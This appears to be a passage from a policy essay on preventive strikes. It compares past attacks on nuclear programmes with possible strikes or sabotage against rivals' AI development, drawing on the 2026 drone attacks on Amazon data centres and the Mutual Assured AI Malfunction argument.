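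Israeli leaders wanted to bomb the reactor before Iraq loaded the fuel, which they expected within months, because bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material towards Baghdad. Israel had tried to persuade France to change or withdraw the project, but was not negotiating limits with Iraq. It was also dissatisfied with inspections that the IAEA considered adequate. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

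Prime Minister Menachem Begin justified the raid by saying that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust. But Hal Brands and David Palkki, who later studied captured Iraqi records, concluded that Saddam wanted a bomb mainly to deter Israel from using its nuclear weapons, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war for the territory Israel had taken in 1967. Such a change would be close to the power shift in the models.

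Scholars disagree about whether the raid worked. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so the raid did close off one route to a bomb. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building nuclear weapons but had no dedicated programme until the attack led Saddam to start one in secret. The new programme was badly run and used enriched uranium, a slower and harder route, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon.

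By then Iraq's nuclear programme had become much harder to hit. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed numerous Iraqi nuclear sites, but Fuhrmann notes that many bombs missed and that some facilities escaped because the Americans did not know where they were, or that they existed. After Iraq lost the war, inspectors dismantled most of what was left. Whether Osirak counts as a success therefore depends partly on Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait, which gave other countries a reason to intervene. It also depends on whether Iraq could have diverted plutonium from the reactor with French technicians and international inspectors present. If it could not, the Israeli strike led Iraq to replace a fairly safe programme with a secret one.

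Israel's 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor had similar advantages, since Syria too had one vital facility and was not close to a bomb. Those conditions make a strike more effective but harder to justify, because an attacker that moves so early has the weakest evidence of danger and the weakest claim to self-defence.

### North Korea, 1994

North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon was already running when IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in the country's plutonium declarations. The agency asked for special inspections, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to make nuclear weapons. It later suspended the withdrawal but continued to resist the inspections.

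In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods containing enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. Once the rods had cooled, North Korea could separate the plutonium and hide it almost anywhere, and bombing Yongbyon would then achieve much less. The Pentagon prepared a strike, and Secretary of Defense William Perry later wrote that he and his colleagues were "prepared to risk a war to stop it". The elder Bush's officials had earlier refused even to discuss using force against the programme. This fits Bas and Coe's prediction that a threatened state will wait to strike until its rival looks close to success.

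American commanders estimated that the first ninety days of a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops, besides civilians. South Korea had considered its own raid on Yongbyon in 1991, but Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery. The United States moved towards sanctions and reinforcements, either of which might have provoked a North Korean attack.

In June 1994 former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung agreed to freeze the nuclear programme and let the inspectors stay. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea would keep its plutonium facilities shut, and in return the United States would arrange two reactors less suited to making weapons, and fuel oil until they were ready.

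The freeze could take effect quickly because it was easy to check. Inspectors were already at Yongbyon and could see whether the reactor was running and whether the rods were still in their pond. The agreement postponed the harder question of how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992, which the CIA thought might be enough for one or two bombs. Inspectors would settle that only when the new reactors were well under way. If the United States had insisted on a full account first, the binding date would probably have come after the deadline.

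The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which inspectors at Yongbyon had no way to detect. The agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. Critics of the deal can point to that test, but its defenders can reply that a strike in 1994 would have risked a large war and missed any plutonium already hidden, and might have delayed the programme by less than eight years.

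### Iran: from warnings to an agreement

Israel and the United States both threatened to attack Iran's nuclear programme, but Israel had less time to act. In 2011 and 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity", in which so much of its enrichment would be inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, that an Israeli attack could no longer stop it. The United States had heavier bombs, so it could wait longer. Israel could wait too, but only if it trusted an American president to act when Israel no longer could. The weaker of two allies can therefore be under more pressure to strike early, even when both want the same result.

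Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said of Iran's nuclear programme in March 2012 that "None of us can afford to wait much longer". But Tamir Pardo, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had argued that a nuclear-armed Iran would not threaten Israel's existence. Fuhrmann listed six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably need to destroy, compared with one each in Iraq and Syria, and thought an attack on Iran was therefore less likely to succeed.

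That September Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had to be stopped before it had enough uranium enriched to 20% for a bomb, which he expected by the spring or summer of 2013. Israel did not attack. Iran kept its stock below that amount, partly by converting some of it into reactor fuel. It may have done this to avoid an attack. If so, the threat slowed the build-up, but it did not stop Iran from installing more centrifuges.

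Sabotage also delayed rivals' build-ups. In *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, Horschig describes a campaign of cyberattacks, explosions and killings of nuclear scientists from 2007 onwards, much of which she attributes to Israel with varying confidence. She calls such operations a third option for governments that find diplomacy ineffective and war unwise.

In November 2013 Iran and six powers, including the United States, reached an interim deal. From January 2014 Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, began to dilute or convert its 20% uranium, halted the main work on a heavy-water reactor, and let inspectors into its enrichment plants daily. In return, it received limited sanctions relief. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the deal a historic mistake because Iran kept its centrifuges. But the freeze addressed the main danger of long talks, which was that Iran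 would use the time to put its program beyond the reach of a strike. The final agreement took another twenty months, during which neither Israel nor the United States had to choose between a strike and a steadily worsening position.

The 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was designed to lengthen Iran's "breakout time". This was how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the work of building it. American officials estimated it at two or three months and wanted at least a year. Iran therefore agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and stop enrichment at Fordow for fifteen years. If inspectors noticed a violation within a month, the other parties would have about eleven months to respond.

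The limits took effect in January 2016, six months after the agreement, once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. Iran took them quickly because most of the sanctions relief depended on it. Critics objected mainly that several limits on enrichment would expire after ten or fifteen years. Breakout time would then shrink again, and Iran might by then be richer and have a more advanced programme. Supporters thought a decade of inspections was still better than an air raid, which even optimists expected to delay the programme by only a few years.

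### Iran: from withdrawal to war

The United States, the threatened state, was the first to leave the agreement. President Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then began to exceed them. Horschig argues that the sanctions had the opposite of their intended effect. In April 2021 Iran blamed Israel for an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant, and within days it began enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. By July 2024 the American secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

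The withdrawal undid much of what the agreement had achieved on timing. The time available to respond to a breakout shrank from many months to so little that inspectors might report it only after Iran had the material for a bomb. The withdrawal also gave Iran less reason to trust the next offer, since an American president had left a deal that inspectors said Iran was honouring.

The United States and Iran resumed talks in April 2025. Trump had given Iran about two months to reach a deal. The two sides met five times but disagreed over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. They planned a sixth round in Oman for 15 June, but Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. On 22 June American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and a site at Isfahan.

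Israel said it had evidence that Iran was moving towards a nuclear weapon, but in March 2025 the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one. Israel had a second reason to hurry. In 2024 it had badly weakened Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had long relied on to retaliate. An attack in June 2025 was less risky for Israel than it had been for years, and Israel could expect Iran to rebuild. A nuclear freeze would not have removed this second reason.

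American officials gave very different accounts of the damage. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later settled on one to two years. Rubio said that Iran was still not enriching eight months later, which is some evidence for the longer estimates, at least for enrichment.

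The strikes reduced Iran's capacity to make new nuclear material, but they also left other governments knowing less about the most dangerous material it already had. Before the attack, IAEA inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had enriched to 60%. The 60% uranium they lost track of afterwards would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

American and Iranian negotiators were talking again in February 2026 and met in Geneva on 26 February. The next day, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said publicly that a deal was within reach and that Iran had agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium. Trump said the same day that he was unhappy with what Iran was offering. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, less than 48 hours after the Geneva round.

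Both men may have been describing the talks accurately. Iran could have made large concessions on its stockpile while refusing to give up enrichment permanently, and a mediator has reason to emphasise progress. Even after a deal in principle, inspectors would have had to find the missing uranium, so the agreement was probably months from becoming binding.

The nuclear risk of waiting, though, looked fairly low. If Rubio was right that Iran was not enriching, another month of talks would have added little or nothing to its uranium stock. The best reply is that the danger lay in what Iran might be hiding. Satellite pictures had for years shown it digging a deep tunnel complex near Natanz, and a small secret plant could have turned the 60% uranium into weapons-grade material fairly quickly. But the attackers reportedly timed the war to kill the Supreme Leader, which weakens that argument.

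Iran responded to the war with attacks on neighbouring states and tankers. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had listed retaliation against Gulf shipping among the consequences American officials would have to weigh. Bombing can destroy centrifuges and tunnels, but it cannot help inspectors find the uranium. The short-lived memorandum of June 2026 might have been a step towards finding it.

### How much timing explains

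The table sets out the timing as the threatened state might have seen it when it decided.

| Decision | Strike deadline | Chance that limits would bind first | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States on China, 1964 | Close, but badly estimated | None, as there were no talks | No |
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Months away at most | None that Israel trusted | Yes |
| United States on North Korea, 1994 | Close | Good, once a freeze was on offer | No |
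| Israel and United States on Iran, 2013 | Close for Israel, later for the United States | Good, once the interim deal was in place | No |
| Israel on Iran, June 2025 | Close, partly because Iran's defences were weak | Uncertain | Yes |
| United States and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | Unclear, as enrichment had reportedly stopped | Disputed | Yes |

North Korea and the Iranian interim deal support the argument about timing most clearly. In both cases, the state building up accepted a simple freeze that inspectors could check almost at once, and the threatened states put off a strike while the harder bargaining continued. Israel's strike on Osirak also fits, because Israel saw a deadline and no agreement that would help. China does not fit. The United States held back despite having no prospect of limits, which shows that states do not always strike even when no agreement can bind in time.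 The attack of February 2026 is also hard to explain by a nuclear deadline, so having more time does not always prevent a strike.

These six decisions about four programmes differ in many ways besides their dates, including the risk of retaliation. Iraq in 1981 could do little to Israel in response, while North Korea could have shelled Seoul and might already have had a bomb or two. A target's nuclear weapons make an attacker more careful, but the attacker may still consider a strike. The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test, but did not do so.

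Alliances also affected the decisions. China was allied by treaty with the Soviet Union in 1963, even though the two had fallen out, which was one reason for Kennedy to ask Khrushchev before acting. Threatened states have often looked for a partner without success. Israel asked Iran in 1977 and the United States in 2007, the Soviet Union asked the United States about South Africa in the 1970s, and Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union about Israel after the Osirak raid. All met with refusal or indifference, and only Israel went ahead anyway. An attack on a large, well-protected programme may therefore depend on whether a stronger ally agrees to join, as the United States did against Iran in 2025.

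Governments may also have motives other than stopping a build-up. Begin bombed Osirak three weeks before an election, though he had been planning the raid for much longer. In 2026 the attackers went after Iran's leadership as well as its nuclear sites, and it is hard to say whether they would have fought the same war over the centrifuges alone. If a government wants to overthrow its rival or has domestic reasons to fight, a faster agreement on the weapons programme may not prevent an attack.

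The fear behind these decisions may be exaggerated. The theory of preventive war assumes that a state that is building up will demand more once it is armed, and will get it. Fuhrmann cites his research with Todd Sechser on more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons were no more likely than others to get their way. If that is right, some states have considered war to prevent a loss of bargaining power that would have been smaller than they expected. The evidence is not decisive, because a state may give way to a nuclear-armed rival before the rival threatens it, and the data would not include such concessions. It also has little bearing on the fear that Begin described, that an enemy would use the bomb.

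## Does the argument hold for dual-use and widely held capabilities?

For a preventive strike to succeed, the attacker must be able to recognise a military build-up, know roughly when it will cross a dangerous threshold, destroy the targets and cause a lasting setback. Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor looked likely to meet all four conditions. A strike that fails any one of these conditions has most of the drawbacks of a successful attack and few of the benefits.

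Civilian use and wide ownership can weaken all four conditions.

| Condition | Effect of civilian use | Effect of wide ownership |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable military build-up | The same equipment has an innocent explanation | There is no single plan or budget to watch |
| A known threshold | Military value grows along with ordinary commercial progress | Several owners may cross it at different times |
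| Targets that an attack can destroy | The attack also hurts banks, hospitals and other users | There are many sites, some in third countries |
| A setback that lasts | Commercial demand pays for replacements | Undamaged owners carry on |

Nuclear technology is also dual-use, and states have repeatedly bombed nuclear facilities. Civilian use alone therefore doesn't rule out a strike, so it helps to ask what kind of dual use is involved.

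### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), split dual use into two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how similar the military and civilian versions are in appearance, development steps and deployment, and on how fast one could be converted into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It is high for cheap technologies with many uses and low for expensive ones with a few specialised uses.

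Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, so an agreement needs more inspection. High integration makes inspection more dangerous, because inspectors will see much that has nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They examined 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period, and found five in the dead zone. Of these, only biological weapons became the subject of a treaty, and that treaty has no means of verification.

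The table applies the two variables to three technologies. The last column extends the argument to strikes, which Vaynman and Volpe do not discuss.

| Technology | Easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | Agreements | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | No | No | Intrusive inspections of a few sites | Few targets, but their purpose may be in doubt |
| Aircraft | Yes | Yes | Limits, with restricted inspections | Recognisable targets, but many of them |
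| AI | Probably not | Increasingly | Few that both sides could accept | Doubtful purpose, many sites and heavy civilian losses |

An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and the two activities look much the same from outside. States have still accepted inspectors, because nuclear sites are isolated and reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can make an attack more tempting by revealing targets. Inspections can also reduce the motive for an attack. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would let Moscow check that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack.

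Military aircraft are easier to recognise, but they have so many uses that free access to air bases would reveal much besides the aircraft. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe therefore let inspectors examine combat aircraft, but only at certain times and places.

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe discuss it only in their conclusion, where they predict that its military and civilian uses will be hard to tell apart and that it will be widely used. Their selection rules exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI in much those terms in their essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the research centres Perry World House and RAND commissioned. Placing AI in the dead zone is a reasonable extrapolation, but the historical cases do not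 test it.

The extrapolation is also weaker for some agreements than for others. An agreement that bans military AI and permits civilian AI needs inspectors who can tell them apart, but a limit on all training above a certain scale does not. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development, whoever is doing it. Monitors would then mainly have to find large collections of chips. People would lose the civilian benefits of whatever the agreement stopped, and inspectors might still learn secrets.

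The same goes for a threatened state looking for a build-up. If it fears an AI system that can do almost any mental work, a company's data centre training such a system is already what it fears, even if the military has no involvement. Telling military from civilian uses matters much more if the state is worried about drones or targeting software.

Vaynman and Volpe's categories can also change over time. In the early 1960s American analysts struggled to tell Soviet missiles from space rockets, which used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into underground silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Military and civilian satellites, by contrast, have become harder to tell apart, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In their 2025 essay, Vaynman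 and Volpe hope that a cartel of leading states and companies could make military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring it to run on separate hardware and isolated networks. This would make other data centres look less threatening, but it would also show an attacker which data centres to bomb.

### No agreed point of no return

Governments could argue about Iran's breakout time because they knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, and inspectors could weigh the stock and count the centrifuges. Nobody has a comparable threshold for AI. Contributors to the 2025 collection were not asked to use a common definition of artificial general intelligence.

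The contributors' dates differ accordingly. Miles Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work that people do on computers. Vaynman and Volpe assume that AI able to match people across most economically valuable work could arrive in the early to mid-2030s. The two milestones differ slightly, but a government that relied on Brundage's date might conclude that its strike deadline had almost arrived, when by Vaynman and Volpe's it might have years to negotiate.

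Commercial development adds to the difficulty. Intelligence officers can try to learn a state programme's schedule, but several companies may be approaching the same capability at different speeds and by different methods. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to publicise their breakthroughs, which would help, but they concede that this visible commercial work could serve as cover for military projects.

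There may be no threshold. If each advance adds only a little to a state's military strength, no single one would justify a war, just as small concessions do not lead to war in Fearon's later model. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. A threatened state that agrees has little reason to strike, while one that expects a sudden jump has a strong reason but can't easily tell when the jump will come.

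### What an attack could destroy

The most advanced AI systems depend on hardware that is easy to find. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see and sabotage one another's projects as long as frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, although they warn that this could change. The Associated Press report *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), carried by WTOP News, points out that data centres' guards and fences are meant to stop intruders, not missiles.

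Data centres are also getting larger. Abu Dhabi plans a campus of about ten square miles that would draw 5 gigawatts of power, as much as 25 data centres of the 200-megawatt size Microsoft is building in the same emirate. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, puts the cost of AI capacity at no less than $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the finished campus would cost at least $250 billion.

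Chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), almost all of the UAE's access to advanced chips comes through Nvidia, and the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval. The rule that lets two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, buy such chips without an export licence expires on 6 April 2027. Washington could therefore use export controls, rather than force, to stop a Gulf state from replacing lost chips.

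Vaynman and Volpe take a different view in their 2025 essay, arguing that AI development lacks choke points. They mention that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American restrictions on chips. This is good evidence that restrictions do not stop a capable rival, but weaker evidence that chips don't matter. A company that has learned to do more with fewer chips may still struggle if it suddenly loses half of them.

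Other inputs spread much more easily. A finished model's weights are a file, so bombing the data centre that trained the model won't destroy them if the builder keeps a copy elsewhere, though it would leave fewer chips to run the model on. Algorithms survive in published papers, code and the memories of the people who wrote them. Assassins have killed Iranian nuclear scientists, but researchers who understand how to train large models work for many companies in many countries.

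Openly released models further limit the damage from an attack. Suppose the best downloadable models are six months behind the best private ones. If an attack destroyed every copy of the builder's private model, the builder could download a replacement and lose only six months of progress, provided it still had enough chips to run it. Attacking after a model has been trained is therefore much less useful than attacking before. The deadline for a strike probably comes before the training run ends, when outsiders know least about what the model will be able to do.

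Karl Mueller, writing on preventive attacks in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. He also notes that an attacker can look for weak points the defender has left unprotected. Both can be true, because having many data centres gives a country little protection if they all depend on the same chip supplier.

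Wide ownership also makes it less clear whom a strike would hit. The Abu Dhabi campus would use American chips on Emirati land, and Core42 is expanding its data centre in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts. MGX, an Emirati fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A state that bombed the campus to slow the United States would also be attacking the UAE, and would leave much of the American AI industry untouched.

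### How long a setback lasts

Suppose that the builder's computing capacity doubles every d months and that a strike destroys a share f of it. If what is left grows at the old rate, the builder is back where it started when 2^(t/d) = 1/(1 − f), so the setback is

t = d × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months.

Let d be six months, the rate that Gan assumes for compute.

| Share destroyed | Setback |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 months |
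| 50% | 6 months |
| 75% | 12 months |
| 90% | 20 months |
| 99% | 40 months |

Each further halving of what is left delays the builder by another six months, so the last few sites matter far more than the first few. Raising the damage from 90% to 99% adds as much delay as destroying the first 90%, but an attacker cannot get that second delay without knowing where the last few sites are.

This is why spreading capacity across many sites helps the builder. Suppose an attack on any one site has an 80% chance of destroying it. If all the builder's capacity is on one campus, the attacker has an 80% chance of destroying everything. If the capacity is split equally among 25 sites and the attacker strikes them all, it will destroy about 80% of the capacity on average, for a setback of about 14 months, but its chance of destroying everything is only 0.4%. The attacker must also get through the builder's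 defences 25 times instead of once, and the war that follows will probably be larger.

The assumption that the builder grows at its old rate is a strong one, because it could grow faster or slower. The next table shows how many months the builder would take to regain its earlier capability, again with invented numbers.

| After the strike | Half destroyed | 90% destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity regrows at the old rate | 6 | 20 |
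| Better algorithms also halve the computing needed every 12 months | 4 | 13 |
| Chip factories deliver everything they would have delivered anyway | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| No replacement chips for a year, then the old rate | 18 | 32 |
| No replacement chips at all, but algorithms keep improving | 12 | 40 |

The third row is the most discouraging for an attacker. When capacity doubles every six months, the next six months' deliveries equal everything the builder already has. If those deliveries continue, and the builder has buildings and power for the new chips, even destroying all its existing capacity delays it by only six months. If a strike destroys half the capacity and a blockade stops new chips for a year, the blockade accounts for 12 of the 18 months of delay and the strike for only six. A state that can cut off the chips may therefore hardly need the strike.

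The United States can cut off chip exports to the Gulf by regulation, but most states lack that power. They would have to attack or blockade the chip factories, and they would probably need the same chips themselves. A state that the United States had already cut off would have less to lose from doing so.

The second and fifth rows are probably too favorable to the builder. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so losing chips would slow that work too.

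A setback of a few months could still matter if an agreement was close. Suppose the builder would finish in month 24 and an agreement could not bind until month 30. Destroying half of the builder's capacity would move completion to about month 30, so the agreement might take effect just in time. But the attack would have to delay the builder by more than it delayed the agreement. The June 2025 strikes on Iran are not an encouraging precedent, because they made later inspection harder.

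### The 2026 attacks on Amazon's data centres

The Iranian drone attacks of 2026 give some idea of how well real data centres withstand attack. Iran launched them in retaliation, not as preventive strikes, the day after the United States and Israel opened the war. The targets were ordinary cloud-computing sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Drones hit two facilities in the UAE directly, and another damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. According to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks and said they had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military, so in this case dual use attracted an attack on a civilian business.

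AWS divides its data centres into regions, each with at least three zones that can take over from one another, but the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other. Halverson wrote in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* that two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired and that the third was under strain from the extra traffic. AWS was describing progress at the UAE sites within days of the strikes.

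Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, citing Business Insider, reports that an internal AWS document listed 14 server racks out of action and five more affected at the worst-hit site, which is not many for a large data centre. The building was also structurally damaged, its cooling had failed, and water from the fire-fighting had got in. An attacker may therefore be able to put a data centre out of use without destroying many of its computers.

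AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. More than six months after the first attacks, over 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five in each. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that on 15 September AWS said it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones.

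AWS said that most customers in both regions had moved before the losses became permanent. Careem, a Middle Eastern ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. But MongoDB, a database company, reported in a September notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that its Bahrain systems were not running and that it could neither move them nor restore them from backups.

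The loss was small for Amazon as a whole. AWS has 39 regions with at least three zones each, for a total of at least 117, and it lost the three in Bahrain and one in the UAE. If all zones were the same size and AWS's capacity doubled every six months, the formula would give a setback of about nine days. Neither assumption is accurate, and AWS has probably grown more slowly, but the setback is likely to be weeks, not years. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

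An AI build-up might not recover as easily as Careem did. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips working together, and there may be no idle collection of that size to move it to, whereas a delivery app can run on spare servers in another country. AI data centres are also larger and more expensive than the ones Iran hit. But a state trying to destroy AWS's worldwide capacity would face a far larger task than Iran, which was not attempting that.

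The attacks have not stopped construction. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found in late October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, though insurance costs had risen sharply and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had delayed some supplies. But the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus. According to Reuters, the UAE is considering spreading the campus across the country, putting some sites underground and adding drone and missile interceptors. These changes would make the same capacity harder to destroy but also more expensive, so the threat of attack can slow a build-up a little even if no attack comes.

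### Less useful strikes, more frightened governments

A threatened state that understood all this would usually expect to gain less from bombing a dispersed AI programme than from bombing a single reactor. In Debs and Monteiro's game with the earlier numbers, a completed programme leaves the threatened state 0.36 worse off and an attack destroys 0.2, so an attack that is sure to work is worthwhile. If the programme is so spread out that an attack has only a 50% chance of stopping it, the attack prevents an average loss of just 0.18, which is less than the 0.2 it destroys. The threatened state should then not attack, even if it is certain that the rival is arming.

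That conclusion depends on how much the threatened state's leaders think it could lose. Suppose they believe that the rival's AI would reduce their chance of winning a war from 70% to zero instead of to 30%. The expected loss rises from 0.36 to 0.63, and a half-effective attack would reduce it by about 0.32. The attack is then worthwhile again, provided the leaders are at least 63% sure that the programme is real.

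Dual use makes such beliefs hard to correct. A threatened state looking at a rival's data centres sees buildings, power lines and company announcements. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do, and notes that companies and individuals have strong commercial reasons to exaggerate its potential. A government might therefore overestimate the danger from a rival's programme because it believed claims the rival's companies made to attract investors.

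Sarah Kreps and her colleagues disagree about whether time would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps has a point about this uncertainty, but a faster race would also give negotiators less time, and racing governments probably would not be open about their progress.

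The kind of attack probably determines whether diffusion or poor visibility matters more. Diffusion is a strong argument against a large bombing campaign, which would be expensive, obvious and likely to miss something important, but a weaker one against a small act of sabotage that a frightened government thinks it can deny. Such sabotage would achieve less, though Mueller warns that small conflicts can grow into large ones.

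Spreading out also makes diplomacy harder. If a builder divides one campus into 25 sites and puts some of them underground, a strike becomes less useful, but inspectors have 25 sites to visit and more reason to suspect there are others. Unless the two sides find another way to count the chips, the agreement will take longer to bind.

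## Would states strike to stop a rival's advanced AI?

A government that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenceless might attack, perhaps starting with sabotage, even though bombing works poorly against a programme spread over many sites. Analysts disagree about how likely this is between the United States and China. Some expect rivals to sabotage any serious bid to dominate the field, while researchers at RAND think the probability of war is low.

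### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, argues that a state trying to become the only one with superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would provoke preventive sabotage by its rivals. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If every state expects sabotage, none should think the attempt worthwhile.

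The argument's first premise is that rivals could not accept either outcome of a state building superintelligence. The builder could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and if it lost control, the system might endanger everyone, including the builder. A threatened state therefore has reason to act whichever outcome it thinks more likely.

The second premise is that rivals would notice in time, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres and intelligence agencies already watch them. The third is that sabotage is feasible. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalating series of options:

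1. Spies find out what the builder is doing and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of a model, or the production of chips.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres' cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make the fourth step unnecessary in most cases. The builder could put its data centres underground, but they estimate this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. The project would still be open to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could attack before it was finished.

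MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A country with submarines carrying nuclear missiles can still retaliate after being attacked, so it has no need to hurry. Under MAIM, a threatened state has to sabotage its rival's AI before the rival finishes building it. MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive strikes, with the same deadline as any other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay that proposes restraint and reassurance instead, calls it a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

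*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. People who want the United States to race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. The paper does not defend either assumption, but argues that if both are true, China and Russia would reasonably see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk a limited war to stop it.

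They argue that the United States could avoid that danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. It might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, in which case the United States might well lose it.

Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that democracies might use AI to secure "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". A planner in Beijing could easily read that as a statement of intent.

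### A jump that rivals see coming

An AI advance fast enough to be decisive may leave rivals too little time to attack it. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid jump in military power and could undermine nuclear deterrents. Other states could keep up with gradual progress by building their own systems, but they would have no time to stop a jump that came without warning.

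| How AI advances | Would the lead be decisive? | Could a rival attack in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradually | Probably not, as rivals can keep up | Yes, but it has little reason to |
| In a jump that rivals did not foresee | Perhaps | No |
| In a jump that rivals foresaw | Perhaps | Yes, if it trusts its forecast |

A threatened state has both a motive and an opportunity only in the last row, and it would have to act on a forecast. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think an attack would be especially likely once a rival's AI was evidently in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. By then the threatened state would have far better evidence, but perhaps very little time to act.

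It may also be hard to tell when an intelligence explosion has begun. Rendall and his co-authors think its early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering behind new AI systems. A government waiting for a clear signal could see only ambiguous evidence for years.

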